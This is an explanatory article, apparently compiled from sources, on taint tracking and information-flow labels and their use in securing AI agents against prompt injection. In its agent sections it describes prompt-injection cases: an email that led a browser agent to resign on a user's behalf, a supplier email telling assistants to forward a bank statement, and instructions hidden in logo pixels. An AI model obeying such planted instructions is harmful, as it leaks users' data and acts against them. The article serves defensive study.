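# Permanent contamination in taint tracking: why one untrusted input marks everything computed from it, and what can remove the mark

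## What does it mean for data to be tainted?

Taint tracking is a computer security technique that marks data by where it came from and carries the mark along as a program computes with the data. It exists because many programs take input from strangers and can do things that no stranger should be able to do. For example, a web shop accepts whatever a visitor types and can delete customer records. An AI assistant reads whatever arrives in its owner's inbox and can send mail in the owner's name. An attacker who cannot trigger these actions directly may still trigger them through the data that the program handles.

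The mark, usually called taint or contamination, records only where data came from. A friendly note from an unknown sender gets the same mark as a forged invoice, because a system can often determine who supplied a piece of data but almost never what the supplier intended.

### A web form and a database

For example, a visitor to a website types a name into a form, and a four-line program looks up the name in a table of customers.

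```
name  = form["name"]
title = "Results for " + name
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.run(query)
```

The query is in SQL, the standard language for databases, which puts text between single quotation marks. If the visitor types Smith, the database looks for customers with that name. In SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites, the visitor types something like `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark closes the text early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer on file.

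A taint tracker starts at a source, a place where untrusted data enters, which here is the form field. It gives `name` the label "untrusted". A label is the security class attached to a piece of data. The tracker then propagates the label to values computed from `name`. The programmer wrote the words "Results for", so they are trusted, but `title` combines them with `name` and becomes untrusted. So does `query`, even though the programmer wrote most of its characters. The last line is a sink, an operation that tainted data must not control, so the tracker stops the program there.

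The tracker stops the program for Smith as well, because it checks only whether a stranger's text has reached a command, not whether that text contains suspicious quotation marks. The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and sends the name separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the database engine then can't interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. The name is still untrusted, but it can no longer control the sink.

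### Two labels and the rule for combining them

Write T for trusted and U for untrusted. The two labels have an order, T ⊑ U, which reads "T lies below U". Data may move up the order and not down it: trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, while a place reserved for trusted data must refuse the untrusted kind. (It takes a moment to get used to this, since moving up means less trust.) When a computation combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers both:

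| ⊔ | T | U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | T | U |
| U | U | U |

The scheme comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which deals with secrecy rather than trust. Its simplest example has two classes, L for unconfidential and H for confidential, and requires only that confidential information not flow into an unconfidential object. The same structure describes taint if L is replaced with T (trusted) and H with U (untrusted).

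Denning counted information as flowing from one class to another whenever information in the first affects the value of information in the second. She then argued that the join follows from what flow means. A result has to lie at or above each of its inputs. Otherwise a system could allow `c := a + b` while forbidding `c := a`, which makes no sense, because anyone can do the forbidden thing by running the permitted one with `b` set to zero. The result also has no reason to lie higher than necessary: if `a` and `b` may each flow into `c` separately, their combination may flow there too. An operator that meets both conditions is a least upper bound, and a finite ordered set of classes with such an operator and a lowest class forms what mathematicians call a lattice. When a program computes a value from inputs a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, security requires

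label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊑ label(b).

The tracker can satisfy this condition in two ways. Some objects have a fixed label. The database's command slot is always T, so the tracker has to refuse a query labeled U. Other objects take the label of whatever they hold, so the tracker raises their label when necessary, as it did with `title`.

Denning assumed that the class of a result depends only on the classes of the inputs, whatever function combines them. The same table therefore gives the class of the result for adding two numbers, copying one letter out of a long text or summarising a hundred documents.

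### Who may read it, and who may have shaped it

Denning's secrets are a matter of confidentiality, or who may read a piece of data, while the stranger's web form input is a matter of integrity, or who may have influenced it. The two properties are independent. A company's payroll file is trusted and secret, and its published price list is trusted and public. A random web page is untrusted and public, and a letter from an unknown customer describing an illness is untrusted and secret.

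A system can track both confidentiality and integrity by giving each piece of data a pair of labels, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) does for AI agents. The paper also describes labels that name people instead of using two letters. A confidentiality label then lists the permitted readers, and combining two documents keeps only the readers on both lists. An integrity label lists the possible writers, and combining two documents merges the lists, since anyone on either list may have contributed to the result.

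An example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* involves only confidentiality, with no attack. Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't yet cleared to see the figures, has emailed to ask about them. After the assistant reads both emails, the permitted readers of its draft reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the reply may not go to Marco without Alex's approval.

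Attacks usually begin by violating integrity. In the database example, a stranger first uses text to take control of a command, and the customers' records leak only after that. A confidentiality rule can limit the damage, but Costa and colleagues point out that it alone does not prevent this kind of attack, because untrusted content can still influence which operation runs.

### An agent that reads its owner's mail

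A large language model on its own turns text into more text. An AI agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that gives it tools, such as functions that read a mailbox, search the web or send a message. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model produces either a final answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, for instance to fetch the three newest emails. If the model requests a tool, the program calls it, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

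The model only requests tool calls. The surrounding program controls whether they run, so it can apply a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. However, although every message in the conversation has a role (the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, or a tool's result), the program joins all the messages into a single string of text before the model processes any of them.

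Taint tracking fits onto this loop fairly directly. The sources are tools that fetch outside material, and the sinks are consequential actions, which are tool calls with effects worth guarding, such as sending a message or moving money. Between the two, the system keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has in front of it when it produces its next output. Microsoft describes an experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, that updates its context label each time a tool result arrives and attaches that label to the next tool call. Under the rule Costa and colleagues give for sinks, a consequential action may run only if the request to call the tool and all of the arguments carry the label T.

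### Why the model cannot do the sorting itself

All this would be unnecessary if the model could recognise a stranger's text as data and decline to act on it. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this failure by planting text in material that an agent will read, to make the agent do what the attacker wants. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker produced against its browser agent. The attacker put an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf.

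In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported no significant use of prompt injection by attackers. That has begun to change. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

When the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection, but the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a parameterised query works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C says more bluntly that inside the model there is only ever a next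 token (a word or fragment of a word) to predict from the text so far.

Role tags tell the model which text came from a tool, but the model may identify a passage's role by its style instead. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal state. It then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning were classified as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words. The tags barely changed the result, which depended on style, and an attacker has full control over style despite being unable to write the tags.

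Could a better model learn the distinction perfectly? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not, so long as trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representation. Suppose a representation is equally likely to come from either kind of text. The best possible guess about its origin is then wrong with probability

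½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie, from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they do not overlap at all. Any overlap therefore means some errors. For single tokens the overlap is certain, because the word "the" starts out as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers of the network, where the numbers also reflect position and surrounding text, the paper assumes overlap rather than proving it, and a good deal rests on that assumption. The error could also be above zero and still be tiny.

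On recent tests, the success rate of prompt injection is getting small. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's own documentation, that no attack on the company's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general benchmark, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate of 2.0% for attackers allowed fifteen attempts against the same model, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate also depends on how the attack arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and on 3.77% of those that came through tools and outside content. These rates are good for a filter but less reassuring for an agent that can empty a bank account,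 since an attacker can easily send another email.

Another reason to track influence, rather than rely on the model to spot commands, is that hostile data can do harm without containing a command. A fake invoice with the wrong account number contains no instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this point about tool arguments, which hostile data can corrupt even when the agent obeys only its user. The label U applies to both the account number and the hidden command.

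### Three emails

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to read her three newest emails and do whatever they call for. One is from a colleague who wants to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. Another is from the finance department, which needs the signed budget back by noon. The third is from an attacker posing as a supplier. Below a few lines of thanks, the attacker instructs any AI assistant reading the email to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address.

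The colleague and the finance department are trusted senders, so the system labels their emails T. The supplier is not a trusted sender, so the system labels its email U, and would do so even if the supplier were genuine. The agent loop adds all three emails to the conversation, and the model's next output will be a request to call a tool. The request might be to move the meeting, return the budget, or forward the bank statement.

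David C relays a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that applies here. When a language model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger should not be able to move the user's meetings or send out her documents. But the user asked for both, and two people she trusts are waiting for them. Nobody has endorsed the supplier's email, which would mean deliberately relabelling it as trusted. Once the agent has read that email, may it still do anything that matters?

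## Why does one untrusted input taint everything computed from it?

Under the usual rule, once the supplier's email is in the conversation, the system will not move the meeting, return the budget or forward the bank statement, no matter how many trusted emails the agent reads afterwards. This follows from a few properties of the join, each of which has a good reason behind it.

### The laws behind the table

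The table for T and U is the smallest useful example of a join-semilattice, which is a set of labels with an operation ⊔ that obeys these laws for all labels a, b and c:

- associativity: (a ⊔ b) ⊔ c = a ⊔ (b ⊔ c)
- commutativity: a ⊔ b = b ⊔ a
- idempotence: a ⊔ a = a

A full lattice also has an operation that finds the greatest label below two others, but Costa and colleagues point out that their agent doesn't need it.

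Associativity and commutativity mean that the grouping and order of inputs don't affect the resulting label. Denning argues that the assignments `d := (a*b)*c` and `d := b*(c*a)` compute the same number, so a system that permitted one and refused the other would be inconsistent. Idempotence means that a label records a kind, not an amount, so two letters from strangers are no more untrusted than one. Ordinary quantities don't behave this way (2 + 2 is not 2), and most of what surprises people about taint comes from thinking of it as a quantity.

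The order of labels can be read off the join. To write a ⊑ b is to say that a ⊔ b = b: the label b already covers a, so adding a changes nothing. It follows that combining never moves a label down, because

a ⊔ (a ⊔ b) = (a ⊔ a) ⊔ b = a ⊔ b,

which is just what a ⊑ a ⊔ b means. Nearly everything below rests on this line.

Two labels have special roles. The identity, written ⊥, changes nothing it meets: ⊥ ⊔ x = x for every x. The top, written ⊤, lies above every label. With only two labels, the identity is T and the top is U. (The symbols are unfortunate, since the T of "trusted" looks like ⊤ and sits at the opposite end.)

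Constants in a program's text get the identity label. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) explains, for secrets, that storing an ordinary constant such as 99 in a variable puts no information there about any other object. The same holds for integrity, because the programmer chose the constant and no stranger influenced it. In the web shop's program, the words "Results for" therefore don't affect the title's label, which is the same as the name's.

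### Why the top label swallows the rest

An absorbing element is one that swallows whatever it is combined with, as zero does in multiplication. The top of a join-semilattice is absorbing, and the proof takes one line. Take any label x. Since ⊤ lies above every label, x ⊑ ⊤, and by the definition of the order this means

x ⊔ ⊤ = ⊤.

Only ⊤ absorbs every label it is joined with. Suppose some label z does too. Then z ⊔ ⊤ = z because z absorbs ⊤, and z ⊔ ⊤ = ⊤ because ⊤ absorbs z, so z = ⊤.

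In the two-label scheme, this gives U ⊔ x = U for both values of x, as the table shows. Only one label can absorb the other in this way, because T ⊔ U can have only one value. No rule can therefore let a trusted input clear an untrusted one as readily as an untrusted input taints a trusted one. By Denning's argument about flow, T ⊔ U is U, the less trusted label.

Denning describes the highest secrecy class in much the same way. Information can enter it from any other class but may not flow from it to another.

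### Why distance does not help

Programs chain thousands of these combinations. As long as nobody deliberately relabels anything, the mark does not fade along the way, because every value's label is the join of the labels of all the sources it derives from, however long the derivation.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. A value that has come straight from a source, with no computation at all, carries the label of that source, so the claim holds. Now take a value v that the program computes from v₁ to vₖ, and assume that the claim holds for each of these. The tracker gives v the label

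label(v₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(vₖ),

where each term is, by assumption, a join of source labels. Associativity removes the brackets and commutativity allows any reordering. If one source reached v by several routes, its label occurs several times, and idempotence removes the duplicates. What remains is one join over all the sources of v, and this is the claim.

The label on v is the join of its sources' labels, regardless of how many steps the computation takes. If any source is labeled U (untrusted), the join is U, because U ⊔ x = U for any label x. So v can be labeled T (trusted) only if every source is labeled T.

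A three-line program in Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, shows the rule at work.

```
x := 2 * get_input()
y := 5 + x
goto y
```

If the input is 20, then x is 40 and y is 45, and the last line jumps to instruction 45. The constants 2 and 5 are clean, but the input is untrusted, so x and y both carry U. The tracker halts the program before the jump, because otherwise whoever supplied the 20 would choose which instruction runs next. Even with a thousand more additions between the second line and the third, y would still carry U and the tracker would still halt the program.

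Denning and Denning used the same kind of induction, on the structure of the program, to prove that their compiler accepts a program only if it is secure. The compiler checks the program before it runs. For the assignment `c := a*2 + b`, it finds the class of `a*2`, which is the class of `a` because 2 is a constant. It then joins that class with the class of `b` and accepts the line only if the result may flow into `c`.

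Nobody can inspect how a language model gets from v₁…vₖ to v. Costa and colleagues know of no precise way to carry labels through a model, so they treat it like any other function and give its output the context label. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) treat the text of a tool call as data in its own right, which inherits the marks of everything the model has seen in the session. If the model rewords an attacker's memo and passes it along as an argument, the argument still carries the memo's mark.

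### Why clean data cannot wash it out

No label can cancel another the way adding −5 cancels 5. Suppose two labels a and b did cancel, so that a ⊔ b = ⊥, the fully trusted label. Combining never moves a label down, so a ⊑ a ⊔ b = ⊥, which by the definition of the order means a ⊔ ⊥ = ⊥. But ⊥ is the identity, so a ⊔ ⊥ = a. Hence a = ⊥, and the same reasoning gives b = ⊥, so two labels combine to the fully trusted label only if both were already fully trusted.

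Adding trusted inputs doesn't remove the mark, for the same reason. One untrusted email joined with ninety-nine trusted ones gives U, just as it does when joined with one. The untrusted email can do as much harm in either case, since an agent needs to obey only one instruction to send out a bank statement. If labels were averaged, the mixture would count as 99% trusted and pass a sink that required, say, 95%, so the busiest mailboxes would be the least protected.

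Whatever label c the tracker joins to a value, the result lies at or above the value's old label, so no sequence of joins can turn U into T. This is slightly stronger than saying that inverses don't exist. Designers who want an operation that removes taint must therefore add it from outside the algebra.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation propagates it. Endorsement is a separate construct, so a reviewer can find every place it occurs. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, goes further and forbids changing a label in place. The system must first display the stored text and receive an acceptance. It then copies the text into a new, trusted block and leaves the untrusted original unchanged.

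Noninterference is the guarantee that untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted results. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) describes endorsement as a deliberate violation of this guarantee. The algebra can't determine when such a violation is acceptable or who may make it, so those decisions require judgement.

### When the label is a list of names

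The absorption proof concerns the top label, and in a two-label scheme every untrusted value is already at the top. In richer schemes it usually isn't. Take the integrity labels that list possible writers, where the join is the union of the lists. A draft based on the colleague's email and the supplier's has the label

{colleague} ∪ {supplier} = {colleague, supplier}.

Adding the budget request changes the label from {colleague, supplier} to {colleague, finance, supplier}, so {colleague, supplier} is not absorbing. Only the set of everybody is absorbing here, and few documents ever reach it. Labels accumulate because a union never removes a name, so once the supplier is on the list, he stays there. Maloyan and Namiot track agents in this way, with tags that record a channel, a sender and a device. A value's record is the union of the tags of everything that contributed to it, so when the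 agent condenses an old conversation into a summary, the summary inherits all of the conversation's tags.

The refusal also lasts as the label changes, provided that the set of labels the sink refuses is closed upwards, meaning that if the sink refuses a label ℓ, it also refuses every label above ℓ. A sink that refuses anything the supplier may have written has this property, because adding names to a list that contains the supplier doesn't remove the supplier. Suppose such a sink refuses a value with label ℓ, and we combine that value with another of any label x. The new label, ℓ ⊔ x, lies above ℓ because ℓ ⊑ ℓ ⊔ x, so the sink refuses the new value too.

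The condition on the sink is easy to break by accident. Suppose a company requires both the manager and the accountant to approve payment orders, and a programmer tries to enforce this with sets of writers. The sink refuses {manager} and accepts {manager, accountant}. An agent can then get the manager's order through without the accountant's approval by mixing in any text the accountant wrote, such as a lunch order. The programmer's mistake is treating a name on the label as proof of approval, when it shows only that the person may have influenced the data.

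Ren and colleagues build upward closure into their model of the attacker. They describe each attacker by the set of parties he controls, and require that if he controls one party, he also controls every party that it has authority to act for. They also require that if he controls neither of two parties, he doesn't control the authority they have in common, which in their scheme is the integrity of a result computed from both parties' data. Together, these conditions mean that a result is untrusted exactly when at least one of its inputs is. So if the supplier is the attacker, replacing each list of names with U if he is on it and T if he is not gives the original two-by-two table.

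Pairs of labels behave similarly. Combining an untrusted, public web page with a trusted, secret payroll file gives a result that is untrusted and secret. The pair "untrusted and public" is therefore not absorbing, but its integrity half stays untrusted. Costa and colleagues' rule for consequential actions depends only on the integrity half, so the refusal stands whatever the other half is.

### The three emails, one at a time

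In the email example, the assistant's context label starts as trusted, because Costa and colleagues treat the developer's instructions and the user's messages as trusted by default. The mail tool may well return all the emails in one batch, but taking them one at a time shows where the label changes.

| What enters the conversation | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's instructions | T | T |
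| The user's request to handle the three newest emails | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| The model's request to read them | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| The colleague's email about the meeting | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| The finance department's email about the budget | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| The supplier's email | U | T ⊔ U = U |
| The model's request to move the meeting | U | U ⊔ U = U |

The last request and each of its arguments get U because the model produced them with the supplier's email in view. Moving a meeting is a consequential action, which requires T on the request and all its arguments, so the program doesn't run it. The model may have ignored the supplier's email and asked to move the meeting only because the colleague wanted it moved. The label would be the same after a successful attack, because it records what could have influenced the request, not what did.

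Suppose the user notices that nothing is happening and types "yes, move the meeting". Her message is trusted, but the conversation it joins is untrusted, so the combination is untrusted too (T ⊔ U = U). Her reply helps only if the system treats it as an endorsement of this particular action, and endorsement is one of the operations outside the algebra.

The mark also spreads through tools that are allowed to run. Looking up Friday in the user's calendar may be harmless enough to permit. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, the result is labeled U even though the calendar entries are trusted, because it takes the join of the labels on the data the tool read, the request that called it and the arguments of the call. The request and arguments count because whoever influences a search influences what it finds. A tool also passes this joined label to anything it writes, so a draft reply saved to a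 folder is untrusted from then on, and the next program that opens it starts with a U.

The order in which the agent reads the emails affects the intermediate labels but not the final one, since the join is commutative. The order matters to the user because an agent that read the colleague's email and moved the meeting, then read the finance department's email and returned the budget, and only then opened the supplier's email would have done both jobs under the label T. But mail programs usually put the newest message at the top, so if a stranger's email arrives last, the agent reads it first.

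The same rule applies to secrets. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a scale with outside recipients at the bottom, the agent in the middle and a person's sensitive records at the top. Once the agent reads one of those records, its context moves to the top too.

### How quickly a long task loses its trusted label

Three emails are few. To see what happens over a longer task, suppose that each input is untrusted with probability p, independently of the others. The result is clean only if every input is, which has probability

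(1 − p)ⁿ

for n inputs. Take p = 0.05, so that one input in twenty comes from outside the trusted circle. This number is an assumption for the sake of illustration, not a measurement.

| Inputs read | Probability that the result is still trusted |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

From the fourteenth input on, the result is more likely than not to be untrusted. Stricter control of the sources only delays this. If one input in a hundred is untrusted, a task with fifty inputs stays clean about 61% of the time, and the chance falls below one half at 69 inputs. As long as each input has the same nonzero chance of being untrusted, the probability of a clean result approaches zero as inputs are added, which is roughly why labels in long-running systems drift towards untrusted.

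Real inputs are not independent. Emails in one thread tend to come from the same people, so untrusted messages arrive in clumps, and for a given average rate, clumping leaves more tasks entirely clean than the formula predicts. But n counts everything the agent reads, including what the task doesn't need, and an agent searching a mailbox for one invoice may read thirty messages. The formula also assumes there is no attacker, who would deliberately try to get a message among the inputs rather than rely on a 5% chance.

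### What to do with data of unknown origin

Everything so far assumes that each source has a known label, but often one doesn't. A file may have been on the disk since before tracking began, or a tool may fetch data without reporting where it came from. Such data is opaque, meaning the system can't establish its origin or how it was made.

A cautious system labels opaque data U. A label is safe if it is at or above the true one, so when the true label could be anything, only the top label, U, is guaranteed to be safe. The two possible errors also have very different consequences. If the tracker labels a trusted file U, it refuses some action that would have been fine, and someone may complain. If it labels an untrusted file T, then by the induction above, everything computed from the file may also get too low a label, and no later step will detect the error.

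*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) shows how untrusted text can arrive unlabelled. An attacker hides an instruction in the pixels of a company logo at the foot of an email. The picture looks normal and contains no text to label. Later, a tool in the agent's pipeline decodes the instruction and outputs it with nothing to link it to the attacker. The paper's remedy is to mark the output of every tool that reveals concealed content as untrusted, even if all the tool's inputs looked clean. This includes tools that read text out of images. Other tools follow the ordinary rule that a result is untrusted if any input is. The system blocks a sensitive call if its records can't resolve something the call depends on.

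Maloyan and Namiot do the same with a contributor that the system cannot list, such as an add-on skill running in a sandbox that the agent's software can't inspect, and deny the action. When a skill bundles several operations, *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tracks each one if its tracker can detect them. If only the outer call is visible, the policy can label the whole skill conservatively. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) is also conservative about tools that run arbitrary commands or start other programs, because it can't determine what they will access or change.

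A language model's opacity is milder because the system knows exactly what was in the prompt, even though nobody can say how the model turned it into an answer. The answer therefore needs only the join of the labels in the prompt. Under this rule, a model that has read only trusted text gives trusted output. The system has to use the top label only when it doesn't know what the input was.

Some trackers seem to do the opposite. In Garby and colleagues' language, a value without a label counts as trusted and public, and Schwartz and colleagues report that trackers typically begin with everything marked clean. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in both cases the tracker is meant to mark untrusted data where it enters. An unmarked value should therefore be one that the programmer wrote or that came from a known trusted place. But this works only if every tool that brings in outside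 material attaches the label. A missing label creates a security hole under a trusted default, while under an untrusted default it would only be a nuisance.

### What overwriting can and cannot end

Permanence has a limit that is easy to miss. Consider the web form again:

```
name = form["name"]      # U
copy = name              # U
name = "Smith"           # T
```

After the third line, `name` is trusted, because in Schwartz and colleagues' rules an assigned variable takes the label of its new value, and the new value is a constant. The assignment overwrote the visitor's text in `name` but did not cleanse it, and the text that survives in `copy` is still untrusted. Taint is permanent for the data and whatever derives from it, but a variable loses its taint when a trusted value replaces the data it held.

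Assigning a new value to a variable removes its mark only if untrusted input had no influence on that value. If the program sets `name` to "Smith" only when the visitor's form contains a particular word, the visitor influences the value of `name` even though the programmer wrote the string. Denning's rules therefore treat the condition as an input to the assignment, and `name` stays untrusted (U).

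Denning describes several early designs that never lower the class of a stored object, even when new contents completely replace the old ones. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a sensitive transfer combines its mark with any mark the destination already has, so a file that once held sensitive data stays marked through later writes. Deleting the file ends the tracking of that path. These sticky labels are safe and simpler to maintain, but their permanence is a design choice, since the algebra would allow lowering the label when the contents are replaced.

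A tracker can also err by marking a value that no stranger can influence. The expression x − x is 0 for every number x, but the tracker uses only the labels of the operands. If x is labeled U, the result is labeled U too, although no later computation could distinguish it from a trusted 0 that the programmer wrote directly. A tracker could have special cases for this expression and a few others like it, but not for every such expression, because Denning and Denning showed that a procedure able to decide in general whether information really flows from one variable to another would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

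Overwriting does little to remove taint from an AI agent's conversation. The surrounding program adds messages to the conversation, and no step replaces the supplier's email with a constant. If the program drops the email to save space, the conversation still contains later messages that the model wrote with the email in its context. If the program replaces the whole conversation with a summary, the summary is derived from the email too. Starting again from an empty conversation does give a trusted context, but one in which the agent has read none of the user's mail.

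## What happened when earlier systems let taint spread?

In 1969, users already had to start again to get a clean label on a computer that tracked secrecy instead of trust. Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* describes this computer, which many people could use at once for classified government and military work. Each file had one of four classifications, from unclassified to top secret, and the system had to classify the files its users created.

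### The high-water mark

ADEPT-50 kept a running record for each job, meaning one user's session. Whenever the job opened a file f, the system updated the record:

mark := max(mark, classification of f)

Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how full a bathtub has been. The system classified each new file at the current mark. Special compartments, such as one for cryptography, also accumulated, by set union, so the record was the join of the labels on everything the job had opened.

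If a user started a memo about the office picnic, opened a top-secret report to check a date, and then saved the memo, the memo became top secret, because the system recalculated a new file's classification when the program closed it. By Weissman's own account, the scheme rarely underclassified files but tended to overclassify those created late in a job. He knew that operations staff worried more about overclassification, while security officers worried more about underclassification.

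A new job started with a low mark. During a job, the user could lower its clearance, but never below the mark. A file's owner could also change its classification by hand, so even this early system had a way to correct labels outside the rule. All the security controls together used about one or two percent of the processor's time.

The usual story about the high-water mark involves a shared dictionary. Someone writing a confidential report looks up a word, and the dictionary becomes confidential. A colleague writing a secret report looks up another word, and it becomes secret. Then someone uses it while writing a top-secret briefing, and most people in the building can no longer open it because they lack top-secret clearance.

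ADEPT-50, as Weissman described it, would not have done this. An existing file kept its classification when a job opened it, so the dictionary would have become top secret only if someone saved a new copy late in a sensitive job. But the system compared an existing file with the job's clearance, not with what the job had read, so a program that had just read a top-secret report could copy it into an old unclassified file, which would stay unclassified. A system can prevent this leak by refusing the write or by raising the file's label. Raising the label makes the dictionary top secret, and the gradual drift of everything towards the most restrictive label later became known as label creep.

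### Refusing the read or demoting the reader

In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation applied these ideas to integrity. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Anyone may read it, so secrecy labels don't protect it, but it must be safe from sabotage because a logistics program depends on it in a national emergency.

Biba's highest level is the most trusted, the reverse of the order used here. Two of his policies have different rules for reading, but both let a process write to a file only if label(process) ⊑ label(file), with T below U as before.

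- Under strict integrity, a process may read a file only if label(file) ⊑ label(process). Its own label never changes.
- Under the low-water mark, a process may read any file, and its label then becomes label(process) ⊔ label(file).

For example, a payroll program that starts with the label T might need a trusted staff list and a table of exchange rates downloaded from the internet.

| What the program tries to do | Strict integrity | Low-water mark |
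| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the staff list (T) | Allowed; program stays T | Allowed; program stays T |
| Read the exchange rates (U) | Refused; program stays T | Allowed; program becomes U |
| Write the payments file (T) | Allowed, but without the rates | Refused |
| Write a draft to a scratch file (U) | Allowed | Allowed |

Biba proved that under both policies, if information passes from file to file through any chain of reads and writes, the last file is never more trusted than the first. However, the program can't pay the staff abroad under either policy, because it has to read the rates before it can write the payments. Strict integrity stops it from reading the rates, and the low-water mark lets it read them but then stops it from writing the payments.

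Biba thought the low-water mark policy was disagreeable in practice. A program that read a lower-integrity file could lose the ability to write to files it needed, and the only way to recover was to restart it. Strict integrity made recovery easy because a refused read left the program unchanged, but it prevented programs from reading many files.

He also considered lowering a file's level to match that of any lower-level program that wrote to it. Careless behaviour would then bring every program and file down to the lowest level anyone had touched, and the policy would reveal improper changes but not prevent them. He rejected it for enforcement, but suggested using the same calculation for auditing, to record a "corruption level" that shows how bad the data behind a file could be. A fourth policy, named after the protection rings in the hardware of the time, kept all levels fixed, allowed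 any read and left each program to check what it had read.

That last policy places a lot of trust in programs, but any integrity policy requires some. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's report, notes that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can write bad data to a file without reading anything. A label that records what a program has read therefore can't guarantee that the program computes correctly.

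### LOMAC and its exceptions

Timothy Fraser's LOMAC, first published in 2000, tested whether people could live with demotion on an ordinary computer. It added Biba's low-water mark to standard Linux without changing the applications. System programs and configuration files were at a high level, and users' files, downloads and the network were at a low one, corresponding to T and U. Files kept their levels, but a high-level process dropped to the low level as soon as it read a low-level file or received anything from the network (Fraser 2001). LOMAC never promoted a process, and any new process inherited its parent's level.

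LOMAC needed little configuration because it classified programs by what they read. It marked a web server as untrusted as soon as the server read data from the network, whether or not the server had been hijacked. From then on, the server could not alter the system's files, even if an attacker gained full administrator privileges over it.

Some programs stopped working under this rule, so Fraser put them on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demoted:

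- `pump`, which asks a server on the network for the computer's connection settings and writes them into a protected configuration file
- `syslogd`, which copies messages from programs at either level into a protected log
- `sshd`, through which administrators log in from elsewhere
- `lup`, with which an administrator could copy a downloaded update into the protected area, presumably after checking it

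Fraser acknowledged that the first two do what LOMAC was designed to prevent. If an attacker took control of a trusted program running at the high level, LOMAC would not stop the program from damaging the system.

LOMAC also had trouble with temporary files, because programs at both levels use the same folder for them. LOMAC set a file's level by its location and treated everything in that folder as low, so compilers and text editors that rely on temporary files couldn't run at the high level. An earlier version had a third, middle level for users' own work, which protected more but forced people to run separate text editors for files at different levels. Fraser left the middle level out of the later prototype because it was too visible to users.

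There is little evidence that people could live with the result. Fraser reinstalled LOMAC on his chief scientist's workstation one evening and forgot to mention it, and the scientist didn't notice for 11 days. He was an expert, but he was only one person and used the machine lightly during that time. LOMAC was also easy to overlook partly because most of the writes it refused were ones Unix would have refused anyway, and it did not protect low-level files from low-level programs. An email assistant works mostly with its owner's messages and documents, which LOMAC left unprotected.

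Later systems loosened the rule or avoided it. DragonFly BSD's manual page *mac lomac.4* describes extra labels that let a program start at a lower level and still be able to raise it again. Windows Vista ran its web browser at a low level from the start, so that a hijacked browser couldn't change system files.

### Why accountants need an upgrade

A company's accounts are among the data it most needs to trust, and nearly everything in them originated outside the company. If the accounts took the join of their sources' labels, the first invoice from a supplier would make them permanently untrusted.

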